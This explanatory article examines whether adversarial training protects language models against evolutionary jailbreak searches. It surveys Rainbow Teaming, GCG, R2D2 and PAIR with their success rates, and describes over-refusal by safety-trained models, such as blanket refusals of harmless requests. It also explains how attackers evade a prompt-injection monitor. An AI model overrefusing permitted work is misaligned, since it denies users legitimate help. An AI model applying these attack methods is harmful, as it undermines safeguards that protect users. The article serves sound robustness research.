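# Whether adversarial training makes language models resist attacks that evolve prompts

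## What adversarial training and evolutionary prompt search are

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers find inputs that make the model fail, pair each one with the response the model should have given, and train the model on the pairs. For a large language model, the inputs are prompts built to draw out something the model ought to withhold, and the right response is a refusal or a safe alternative. Evolutionary prompt search looks for such prompts automatically. A program keeps a pool of candidate prompts, sends them to the model, scores the replies, and produces new candidates from the ones that did best.

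The two methods can be tested against each other by training a model on attacks and then running the search again on the trained model. This test is hard to pass, mostly because the attacker moves last. The model stays fixed after training, so the attacker can query it, discard prompts that no longer work and build on those that still do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for image classifiers. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, so the defender has to show that no such attack exists.

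The two main kinds of attack on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working on the user's task. These instructions divert the model from that task.

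### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training down as a single optimisation problem. They had image classifiers in mind, but work on language models still starts from the same formula, set out here in two steps:

$$W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

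$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; W_{\theta}(x,y)$$

The first line is the inner part of the problem, and the second is the outer part. The input $x$ is, say, a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes. The model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The inner part, the maximum over $\delta$, is an attack in which the attacker chooses the permitted change that makes this model do worst on this input. The resulting loss is $W_{\theta}(x,y)$. The outer part, the minimum over $\theta$, is training, which adjusts the parameters to make the average of this worst-case loss as small as possible. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes that average, taken over examples drawn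 from the data $\mathcal{D}$.

If developers solved this problem exactly and the remaining loss were close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ would fool the model, but changes outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might. In practice, developers use an attack algorithm instead of computing the exact maximum, so the guarantee depends on how close the algorithm comes to finding the worst change in $\mathcal{S}$.

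For language models, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the inner problem this form:

$$\hat{x}^{*}=\arg\max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{B}(x,y)} \log p_{\theta}(y\mid\hat{x})$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a harmful answer to it (in the image formula, $y$ was the right answer), and $\mathcal{B}(x,y)$ is the set of jailbreak prompts the attacker can search. The term $p_{\theta}(y\mid\hat{x})$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ after reading $\hat{x}$, so $\hat{x}^{*}$ is the prompt that makes the harmful answer most likely. The outer problem combines an adversarial loss, which trains the model to respond harmlessly even to $\hat{x}^{*}$, with a utility loss, which preserves its ordinary abilities. The utility loss is needed because, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observed in *Baseline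 Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, a model trained only on harmful prompts soon refuses everything, including harmless requests.

The inner search takes the most computation. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can compute a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest, and step along it. Even strong adversarial training on continuous data such as images uses fewer than ten such steps for each training step, according to Jain and colleagues. Text can't be changed in small steps like this, since an attacker either swaps a word or leaves it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on text, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to produce one suffix of 20 tokens (words or word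 fragments). *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) still gives the number of candidate evaluations as the reason such attacks require so much computation inside a training loop. One way to reduce the computation is to perturb embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens, instead of the tokens themselves, which *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes as orders of magnitude more efficient.

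### Training on a fixed collection, and training in the loop

Gathering attacks once and training on that fixed collection takes less compute, but even a large and varied collection contains only prompts made before training began. In-loop adversarial training instead generates new attacks against the current model as it changes. Once the model has learned to refuse a prompt, the attacker drops it and searches for another weakness, whereas training on a fixed collection keeps repeating the prompt after the model has little left to learn from it.

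Jain and colleagues tested training on a fixed collection of harmful prompts, using LLaMA-1-7B, an open model from Meta. While teaching the model to follow ordinary instructions, they drew one in five training examples from a collection of harmful prompts written by human testers, each paired with a stock refusal. They then attacked with GCG, limited to 513,000 model evaluations across two models. The attacks succeeded 96% of the time, the same rate as without the harmful prompts in training. The rate was 95% for a variant that started from a model already trained to follow instructions. This is a weak test of fixed collections, because the training barely taught either model to refuse plain requests and so could hardly have taught them to refuse disguised ones. With no attack at all, the first model still complied with 94% of the harmful requests and the variant with 89%.

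*CoER* (2026) is a current in-loop design for defending against prompt injection. It trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other's current versions and versions saved earlier in training.

### One generation of an evolutionary search

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever the next proposals will depend on. In an evolutionary attack, the attacker updates a population of prompts. The target is the model under attack, the mutator is a model that rewrites prompts, and the judge is a model or rule that scores the target's replies.

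A harmless example shows the mechanics. Suppose a developer has trained a target never to name a colour, and an attacker wants it to write the word "blue". The judge scores each reply from 0 (a flat refusal) to 10 (the word appears). The scores here are invented. The population starts with three prompts:

- "Name a colour." The target declines. Score: 0.
- "What does the sky look like at noon in summer?" The target describes a bright, cloudless sky and leaves the colour out. Score: 4.
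- "Write two lines for a paint catalogue." The target mentions "the shade of deep water". Score: 6.

Selection drops the request for a colour and keeps the sky and catalogue prompts as parents. The mutator receives both, along with their replies and scores, and writes two new prompts. The first is a mutation of the catalogue prompt, "Write two lines for a paint catalogue and give each paint a name." The target makes up names with no colour in them, and the judge gives it 5, lower than its parent's score. The second combines the two parents into "Write the paint catalogue entry for a summer sky at noon." The target's reply contains "sky blue", and the judge gives it 10. The update then pools parents and offspring and keeps the best three, with scores of 10, 6 and 5, to start the next generation.

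The intermediate scores matter a great deal. Had all three starting prompts scored 0, selection would have had nothing to choose between.

Suppose the developer now trains the target to refuse the winning prompt. Replaying the same five prompts would produce no successes, and the defence would look perfect. A search restarted on the new target would begin with the paint catalogue prompt, at a score of 6, and evolve new prompts from it. Its success would depend on whether the target learned the rule about colours or only learned not to write catalogue entries about the sky.

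*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general algorithm in the same terms: choose parents by fitness, vary them by mutation and recombination, and choose survivors from the old and new candidates together. Some versions, like the MAP-Elites algorithm, replace the single population with an archive, a grid that keeps the best prompt found for each combination of features such as topic and style. All versions optimize the judge's score, and a lenient judge can give high scores to prompts that don't work as attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

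### Other attackers, and the access they need

Nasr and colleagues, who used evolutionary search and its three main alternatives, sort the attacker's access to the target model into three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states and compute gradients. A black-box attacker with logits can't see the model's internals but receives its numerical scores for each possible next token. A generation-only attacker sees only the text the model generates.

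| Attacker | Source of new prompts | What carries over between attempts | Least access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Gradients that suggest token swaps | The current string | Gradients, so normally white-box |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model | The attacker model's weights | Generation only |
| Evolutionary search | A mutator, often a language model | A population of prompts | Generation only, if a judge can score the text |
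| People | Their own ideas | Experience | Generation only |

Gradient search uses the most information, but its results on text are disappointing. Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

In a reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model earns a reward when its prompt succeeds, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded prompts more likely. Nasr and colleagues' attacker gets five tries per session, sees the reply and the score after each, and runs 32 sessions for every example. This method can overlap with evolutionary search. The reinforcement-learning attacker in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) also receives the best suffix found so far for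 each example, which is a form of selection.

Evolutionary search can work from the target's text output alone, which suits commercial systems that expose nothing more. But AutoDAN, an early evolutionary jailbreak method, needs the probability the target assigns to a harmful answer, which it uses to score prompts. Dong and colleagues warn that published attacks tend to vary the prompt representation, scoring, feedback and query budget all at once. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that evolution itself helped.

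People are still formidable attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, their search attack succeeded 69% of the time. The human participants collectively succeeded every time, though a success by any one of them counted for the whole group.

### Static tests, adaptive attacks and success rates

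A static test set is a list of attack prompts that stays the same for every model tested. Such lists take little compute to run, and their results are easy to compare across models. Using them also assumes that the attacker does not adapt, as *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) notes of two standard ones, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the defence. Under Athalye and colleagues' strict definition, the attacker designs it after the defence has been fully specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and may do). An evolutionary search always adapts a little because it responds to the target's replies, but an off-the-shelf search with default settings does not meet the strict definition and can be much less effective than an attack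 that does. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs an assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. Their search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how MELON works. When they gave the mutator a full description of the defence, the success rate rose to 95%, because the mutator found injections that took effect only in the first run.

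Attack success rate (ASR) is either the share of attack attempts that succeed or the share of attack goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ greatly. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed across five goals, the ASR is 2% by attempt and 50% by goal. The figure by goal also rises with the query budget, the number of times the attacker may query the target for one goal, so it means little unless the budget is given.

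Researchers disagree about how large that budget should be. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting attackers by the number of model evaluations, and argued that a defence is worth having if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power and would not credit a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours. The first standard concerns deterring attackers, while the second concerns whether a weakness exists at all. If a defence makes an evolutionary search use ten times as many queries to break a model, it is an improvement by the first standard, even though the model still has the weakness that matters under the second.

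### What image classifiers taught

Most of these arguments came up earlier in computer vision. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker shift each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 256. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner maximum. PGD takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the permitted limits after each one. They reran PGD on the current model throughout training. The finished classifier was right on 87.3% of untouched images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. The same kind of network without adversarial training was right on 95.2% of untouched images, so the gain in robustness came with a loss of 7.9 percentage points in accuracy on those images.

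Generating attacks during training was not enough to make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues replaced PGD with an attack that takes a single gradient step, and allowed large perturbations, the network learned to handle the narrow range of examples that attack produces but showed no robustness to PGD.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven of them relied on what they called obfuscated gradients: the defences left gradient attacks without a useful direction to follow, while the adversarial images were still there to find. New attacks that worked around the obstruction broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The PGD-trained classifier was one of the two that did not rely on the effect, and it held at 47% accuracy. The other had trained partly on attacks precomputed against an earlier model. It managed 16% accuracy at a perturbation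 size where PGD training gave over 70%. (That is not a clean comparison, since the precomputed version also used single-step attacks during training and an extra loss term.)

One of the broken defences, which re-encoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, is especially relevant to language models. Its developers used in-loop adversarial training, but the attack they designed for the encoding was a weak inner search. The defence scored 80% against that attack and 30% against Athalye and colleagues' stronger one, which was worse than PGD training with no encoding.

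The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concluded that PGD training protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that adversarial training makes language models robust to the types of attack they were trained on.

Text makes both conditions of the original guarantee harder to meet. The set $\mathcal{S}$ was small and well defined for images, because a change had to be invisible to a person. Jain and colleagues observe that nobody inspects prompts that way, so an attacker may write anything that fits in the model's input. The inner search is also less reliable for text. For images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several examples and kept arriving at similar loss values, which is decent evidence that other gradient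 attacks would not do much better. Nasr and colleagues say that their own automated attacks on language models are less reliable than PGD is on images. When a search fails against an adversarially trained language model, the model may have become robust, or the search may have been too weak to find the attacks that still work.

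## Llama 2 trained on evolved prompts and searched again

In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues ran the most direct early test of adversarial training against an evolutionary attack. They evolved attack prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small chat model from Meta, trained the model to refuse them, and then ran the same search again. Before training, 92% of the prompts in the search's final collection worked. After training, 0.3% of the earlier prompts they had held out of training still worked, but 39% of the prompts in the new search's collection did.

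Llama 2 came out in 2023, so these scores don't indicate how current models would fare. The experiment's design is still relevant because it searched for attacks again after training, while many later papers train a model on generated attacks and then test it only on a fixed list.

### MAP-Elites

An ordinary evolutionary search usually ends up with many versions of one good solution. If role-play prompts score well early, their offspring soon fill the population. That is fine for an attacker who needs one working prompt, but a developer who trains on the result will mostly teach the model to resist role-play prompts.

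MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, gets around this by letting each candidate compete only with candidates of its own kind. It belongs to a family of methods called quality-diversity search, which look for a collection of solutions that are individually good and different from one another. The search needs two functions. The fitness function $f(x)$ measures how good a solution $x$ is, and the descriptor function $d(x)$ gives its kind, for instance its topic and style. The archive is a grid with one cell for each kind $z$, and the search tries to find the best occupant for every cell:

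$$x_z^{*}=\arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x)$$

The algorithm starts by placing some random solutions in the grid. In each iteration, it picks a solution from the grid at random, alters it, and computes the fitness and descriptor of the result. The descriptor determines which cell the new solution belongs to. The algorithm stores the new solution there if the cell is empty or if the new solution is fitter than the current one, called the elite.

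The harmless example from the previous section, in which an attacker wants a target to write "blue", shows how an archive differs from an ordinary population. Suppose the archive has topics as rows and formats as columns. The winning catalogue entry for a summer sky, which scored 10, sits in the cell for weather and catalogues. A poem about the weather that scores 4 would soon drop out of an ordinary population, but the archive keeps it in its own cell until a better weather poem replaces it. Meanwhile, it can serve as a parent for prompts in other cells, perhaps a poem about clothing that scores 9. Researchers call such intermediate solutions stepping stones.

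### The Rainbow Teaming search

Samvelyan and colleagues built an archive of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. Each cell holds one prompt. The risk categories include fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, and the styles include role play, slang, misspellings and appeals to authority. People chose both lists in advance, and the search can't add to them. The search doesn't need an existing collection of attacks, because a language model writes the first prompts from the risk categories alone.

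Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The program draws a parent prompt from the archive, with equal chances for all.
2. It draws the cell that the new prompt should fill, favouring cells with low fitness. Fitness here is the probability that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, assigns to the target's reply being unsafe.
3. The mutator, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rewrites the parent twice, first for the new risk category and then for the new attack style.
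4. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. The target replies to the new prompt.
6. The judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares this reply with the one that the cell's current prompt produced and picks the more harmful. The prompt behind that reply keeps the cell.

Standard MAP-Elites makes a new solution first and works out afterwards where it belongs. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first. This saves having to classify each prompt, and it stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories. It also lets the search concentrate on cells where the target is still holding out. The rule for drawing a cell is

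$$p(z)\propto e^{-F[z]/t}$$

where $F[z]$ is the fitness of the prompt in cell $z$ and the temperature $t$ is 0.1. A cell with fitness 0.1 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to come up as a cell with fitness 0.9 ($e^{8}\approx 2{,}981$). The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, which would send the search back to cells it had already solved. This looks like a misprint, since the comment beside the formula and the main text both describe a bias towards low fitness.

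Step 6 compares pairs because a numerical score has a ceiling, and once a prompt reaches it, the search cannot recognise a better one. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the judge with Llama Guard's probability. The resulting prompts did better when Llama Guard graded them and worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search had selected prompts that exploited Llama Guard's quirks. The archive also stopped changing early.

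The search takes a lot of computation. Each iteration makes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, each for a whole batch of prompts. A run of 2,000 iterations therefore makes 14,000 batched calls, and typically took about two days on a large cluster. The paper gives the batch size as 16 in one place and 32 in another, so one run generates between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates to fill 100 cells.

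The attack success rate (ASR) in this experiment is the share of prompts in the final archive that draw an unsafe reply. Each of those prompts was selected from hundreds of attempts, so the ASR partly reflects the number of attempts allowed. With GPT-4 grading the replies, the ASR after 2,000 iterations was about 92% for both Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for two other small open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger size did not protect Llama 2, as the ASR was at least 90% for the 13B and 70B versions too.

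The search did not use GPT-4, so it could not optimise against GPT-4's verdicts. On a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 81% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 83% of the time. Four of the paper's authors did the annotation, but they did not know what success rate to expect.

### Whether earlier prompts help

Two ablations, experiments that remove one component to see its effect, tested whether the search benefits from building on earlier prompts. In the first, the mutator never sees a parent prompt and writes every prompt from scratch. In the second, the mutator sees a parent, but the new prompt can compete only for the parent's cell. Samvelyan writes in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), that both variants otherwise match the full method.

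The full method beat both variants against Llama 2-chat 7B, so earlier prompts are worth keeping, partly because they can seed other cells. A prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

Samvelyan and colleagues plot that comparison as curves, but they give numbers for a similar test on trivia, where the search looked for questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers wrongly and Llama 2-chat 70B answers better. When the search reused earlier questions, it filled 97% of the cells and reached a mean fitness of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 without reuse. Reuse also made the questions more varied, with a self-BLEU (a measure of word overlap within a set of texts) of 0.50, compared with 0.60 for questions written from scratch.

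This is better evidence for evolving prompts than most attack papers offer. It avoids the problem Dong and colleagues raised because the methods compared differ only in their use of earlier prompts. However, the safety comparison covers only one target model and does not show whether an archive search beats other kinds of attack.

The finding is bad news for a developer who patches most of a model's weaknesses, because an attacker who finds one working prompt in a remaining weak spot can use it to evolve prompts for the rest of the grid.

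### Training on 1,200 refusals

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They used 12 archives (1,200 prompts) for training and held back 3 (300 prompts) for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote a safe refusal for each training prompt, following a handwritten system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that it reproduces given answers, in this case the refusals. They generated no new attacks during training.

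Splitting by archive was sensible because prompts within an archive often descend from one another, and a random split of all 1,500 would have put closely related prompts in both the training and test sets. But every archive covers the same 100 cells, so for each test prompt the training set contained 12 prompts with the same risk category and attack style, produced by the same mutator and evolved against the same target. The held-out prompts therefore test how well the trained model resists further runs of the old search, and are a much weaker test of how well it resists less familiar attacks.

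| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the 300 held-out prompts, GPT-4 grading | 92% | 0.3% |
| ASR on the 300 held-out prompts, Llama Guard grading | 95% | 0.7% |
| ASR in the final archive of a new 2,000-iteration search | 92% | 39% |
| ASR of PAIR, another automated attack | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
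| Safety score from a reward model | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

Rates of 0.3% and 0.7% on 300 prompts amount to about one and two prompts, so training had made the old attacks effectively useless.

The PAIR result is only weak evidence that this protection extends to other attacks, because PAIR had barely worked on the original model. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly based on the target's replies, and the researchers tested it on JailbreakBench, a list of 100 harmful behaviours. Only 14 of its 2,000 prompts succeeded against the original model, covering 11 behaviours. (The 14% seems to be those 14 prompts divided by the 100 behaviours.) Rainbow Teaming got 66 successes across 41 behaviours with half as many prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues also don't specify whether they ran PAIR afresh on the trained model or replayed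 its old prompts, and those two procedures gave very different results for their own attack.

The training appears to have reduced the model's general performance only slightly. Its score fell by half a percentage point on GSM8K and 0.7 points on MMLU. Its helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model that estimates how people would rate a reply, fell by 0.005. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this last drop to training only on attack prompts and expect that adding ordinary helpful examples would cancel it.

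The researchers also ran the search on Llama 2 without the fine-tuning but with its original system prompt, which told it to be safe as well as helpful. The ASR reached 51% with GPT-4 grading, compared with 39% after fine-tuning. The prompt therefore lowered the ASR by 41 percentage points, about three quarters of the 53-point reduction from fine-tuning. With Llama Guard grading, the search still reached 74%. Llama 2's developers had already stopped using the prompt by default because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

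### Why 0.3% and 39% are both correct

The two figures come from the same trained model and look incompatible. The difference lies in which model the prompts were selected against. Write $\theta_0$ for the original model and $\theta_1$ for the trained one. Let $A(\theta)$ be the archive that a search against model $\theta$ produces, and let $u_{\theta}(x)$ be 1 if prompt $x$ draws an unsafe reply from $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The three headline results are then averages over archives:

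$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A(\theta_0)}[u_{\theta_0}(x)]=0.92$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A(\theta_0)}[u_{\theta_1}(x)]=0.003$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A(\theta_1)}[u_{\theta_1}(x)]=0.39$$

In the second line, the trained model is tested on prompts evolved against the original model. The search kept those prompts in their cells because the original model failed on them, and training then removed nearly all of those failures. In the third line, the search queries the trained model, discards the prompts it refuses and evolves new ones from the rest.

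Some invented numbers show how much the two can differ. Suppose the mutator could write 10,000 different prompts for one cell. The original model fails on 2,000 of them, and the trained model fails on only 20 of those 2,000. A successful prompt from the old search then has a 1% chance of still working. But an attacker who tries 400 prompts at random against the trained model, roughly the number each cell gets in a Rainbow Teaming run, has about a 55% chance of hitting at least one of the 20. Selection would raise that chance, because the search can build on near misses.

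In this example, training has cut the number of weak points by a factor of 100, but a patient attacker still succeeds more often than not. Something similar probably happened to Llama 2. The same search with the same number of iterations left 61% of the archive's prompts without an unsafe reply, up from 8% before training. The model had learned more than a list of 1,200 forbidden prompts, but much less than the 0.3% figure alone would suggest.

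Grading errors can't plausibly explain the gap between a few successes in a thousand and 39%, though the 39% might be off by a fair amount, since GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed on about one reply in five.

The 39% is probably an underestimate of what an attacker could do. The researchers used their search unchanged, so it was not an adaptive attack by Athalye and colleagues' strict definition, and they stopped it after 2,000 iterations. An attacker who knew about the training could have rewritten the mutator's instructions to avoid whatever the model had learned to recognise, or run the search for longer.

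### What the experiment left out

Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between search and training would make the model even more robust, but they stopped after one round. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) later ran such rounds with a reinforcement-learning attacker in *Active Attacks*. Samvelyan's group also attacked the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 but fine-tuned only the 7B version, so their experiment doesn't show whether larger models gain more or less from the training.

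The more serious omission is a direct test of whether the model refuses harmless requests. All 1,200 training examples ended in a refusal, which risks the blanket refusals that Jain and colleagues had observed. GSM8K and MMLU are unlikely to reveal a milder form of the problem, because a model could solve school mathematics as well as before and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. The tiny drop in the helpfulness score is reassuring, but that score is an average over ordinary conversations and could hide a change in how the model handles the few requests that merely sound dangerous.

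*Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language* (Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. The study used ten attack styles modelled on Rainbow Teaming's to generate 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones on the same topics. It compared general-purpose models with the PLLuM family, whose safety training had included attacks in Polish. The PLLuM models gave unsafe replies to about 1% or fewer of the harmful prompts, compared with 20% to 64% for the others. They also refused 5% to 9% of the harmless prompts, while every other model refused less than 1%. The PLLuM models differ from the others in more than safety training, so it may not explain the whole difference.

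Krasnodębska and colleagues call their Polish paper a reproducibility study, but they reproduce only the method for generating prompts. Their version has no archive or selection, and they did not train a model and search it again.

### Later tests of the same kind

Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of the training experiment on a newer model. Samvelyan reports in his thesis that Rainbow Teaming helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. It is unclear whether the Llama 3 model that the search broke with a 92% success rate had already received that training. If it had, the result would be discouraging.

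Researchers have since developed new versions of the attack. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticizes the original search for storing only one prompt per cell and spending a lot of computation on comparing pairs of replies. Ferret, a variant from 2024, ranks candidate prompts by score, and another variant, Ruby Teaming, keeps a memory of earlier versions. A developer who reran the 2024 search today would be testing against an outdated attack.

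Studies that train models on generated attacks have often tested them on fixed sets of prompts. *AutoRed* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 2,000 generated attacks, mixed with 7,000 general instructions to keep the model from becoming overcautious. The attack success rate fell on existing safety benchmarks, including by 25.2% on a set of prompts unlike those in training. These benchmarks correspond to the fixed test on which Samvelyan and colleagues measured 0.3%, and *AutoRed* has no counterpart to the 39% they found by searching again after training.

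*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test. Its attack is a tree search. An attacker model writes three variations of each surviving prompt, a judge scores the target's replies out of 10, and only the ten best prompts advance to the next round, for up to ten rounds. Several searches run in parallel, each from the point of view of a different invented person, such as a doctor or a curious student. Without personas, and with Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the search succeeded on about 58% of 50 harmful goals against GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. With six personas it succeeded on 97%, but the average number of queries per goal rose from 56 to 90.

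The researchers then trained models from three families on the prompts they had found. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original model unchanged. The main results were excellent. In one case, recall (the share of adversarial prompts that the model correctly treats as adversarial) rose from 0.36 to 0.99.

Morasso and colleagues also searched the trained models again, with far more mixed results. The ASR fell from 100% to between 33.7% and 75.9% for Granite, a model family from IBM, and to between 8% and 31.3% for Alibaba's Qwen. For Llama it fell by three percentage points at most. They conclude that the trained models resist further attacks, which is fair for Qwen but hard to defend for Llama. Even where training didn't stop the attacks, it increased the number of queries the new searches needed.

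These rates are based on harmful goals, whereas Rainbow Teaming's are based on prompts in an archive, so they aren't directly comparable with the 39%. In both cases, though, the models resisted nearly all the attacks already collected, while a new search still had a substantial success rate. That success rate varies so much between model families that the Llama 2 result can't serve as an estimate for any other model.

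## Training against gradient attacks generated during training

Samvelyan and colleagues collected all their attacks before training began. The best-known methods for generating new attacks while a language model trains use gradients to find them. These attacks look nothing like the prompts an evolutionary search would produce, so the training helps against evolutionary search only if the model's resistance generalises beyond the optimiser it was trained against.

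In the best-documented case, training against gradient attacks gave a model little resistance to other kinds of attack. Gradient attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against the trained model, compared with 69.5% for a similar model without the training. For a search that rewrites prompts in ordinary language, the rates were 60.8% and 66.5%. Methods that perturb a model's embeddings require less compute and have done better, though on small tests.

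### Greedy coordinate gradient

GCG appends a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request. It looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase $t$, usually the opening words of a compliant answer. If $x$ is the request with its suffix, GCG tries to minimise the loss

$$L_{\text{GCG}}(x)=-\log p_{\theta}(t\mid x)$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of this loss at every position in the suffix to estimate how the loss would change if a different token were there. The estimate is crude because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change. The attacker therefore picks 512 promising single-token swaps, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Over 500 steps, this adds up to the 256,000 evaluations per suffix mentioned earlier.

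Jain and colleagues thought that generating gradient attacks during training would take too much computation. In 2023, producing a single suffix could take hours on several GPUs, and they estimated that GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. They trained on prompts written by people instead, which gave the poor results described earlier.

GCG suffixes are easy to recognise because they are mostly gibberish. A filter that blocked text to which a language model assigned low probability let through at most 1% of them. A model could also learn to recognise the suffixes during training, which would protect it from GCG without making it better at recognising harmful requests.

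### R2D2

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, made in-loop training with GCG affordable by reusing unfinished attacks. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), maintains a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. It improves each with five GCG steps against the current model and returns it to the pool.
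3. It updates the model on the improved prompts and on some ordinary conversations.

Every 50 training steps, the program also resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The pool resembles the population in an evolutionary search, but the program never selects among the prompts or combines them.

The model minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p_{\theta}(t\mid x)\big)$$

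$$L_{\text{toward}}=-\log p_{\theta}(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{away}}+L_{\text{toward}}+L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The away loss makes the target phrase that GCG optimizes for less likely, and the toward loss makes a fixed refusal more likely. The last term is the usual fine-tuning loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful.

Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one A100 GPU to run a full GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, running eight new attacks at each of the 500 training steps would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours. Because its inner search was weaker, R2D2 took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight GPUs), including the training itself. A prompt that stayed in the pool for the entire run received about 111 GCG steps on average, compared with 500 in a standard attack, and most prompts received fewer because of the resets.

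The trained model still resisted full-length GCG attacks, which never reached a low loss against it, but it resisted other attacks less well. The table below compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chat model fine-tuned from the same base model (Mistral 7B), and with Llama 2-chat 7B. ASR here is the share of finished attack prompts, across 400 harmful behaviours, that produced the intended behaviour. GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP each searched against the model under test, with different budgets.

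| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2-chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| GCG suffixes made for other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| AutoDAN (evolves handwritten jailbreaks) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the prompt) | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP (a tree search with a similar rewriter) | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
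| Plain request, no attack | about 66% | 14.2% | 0.8% |

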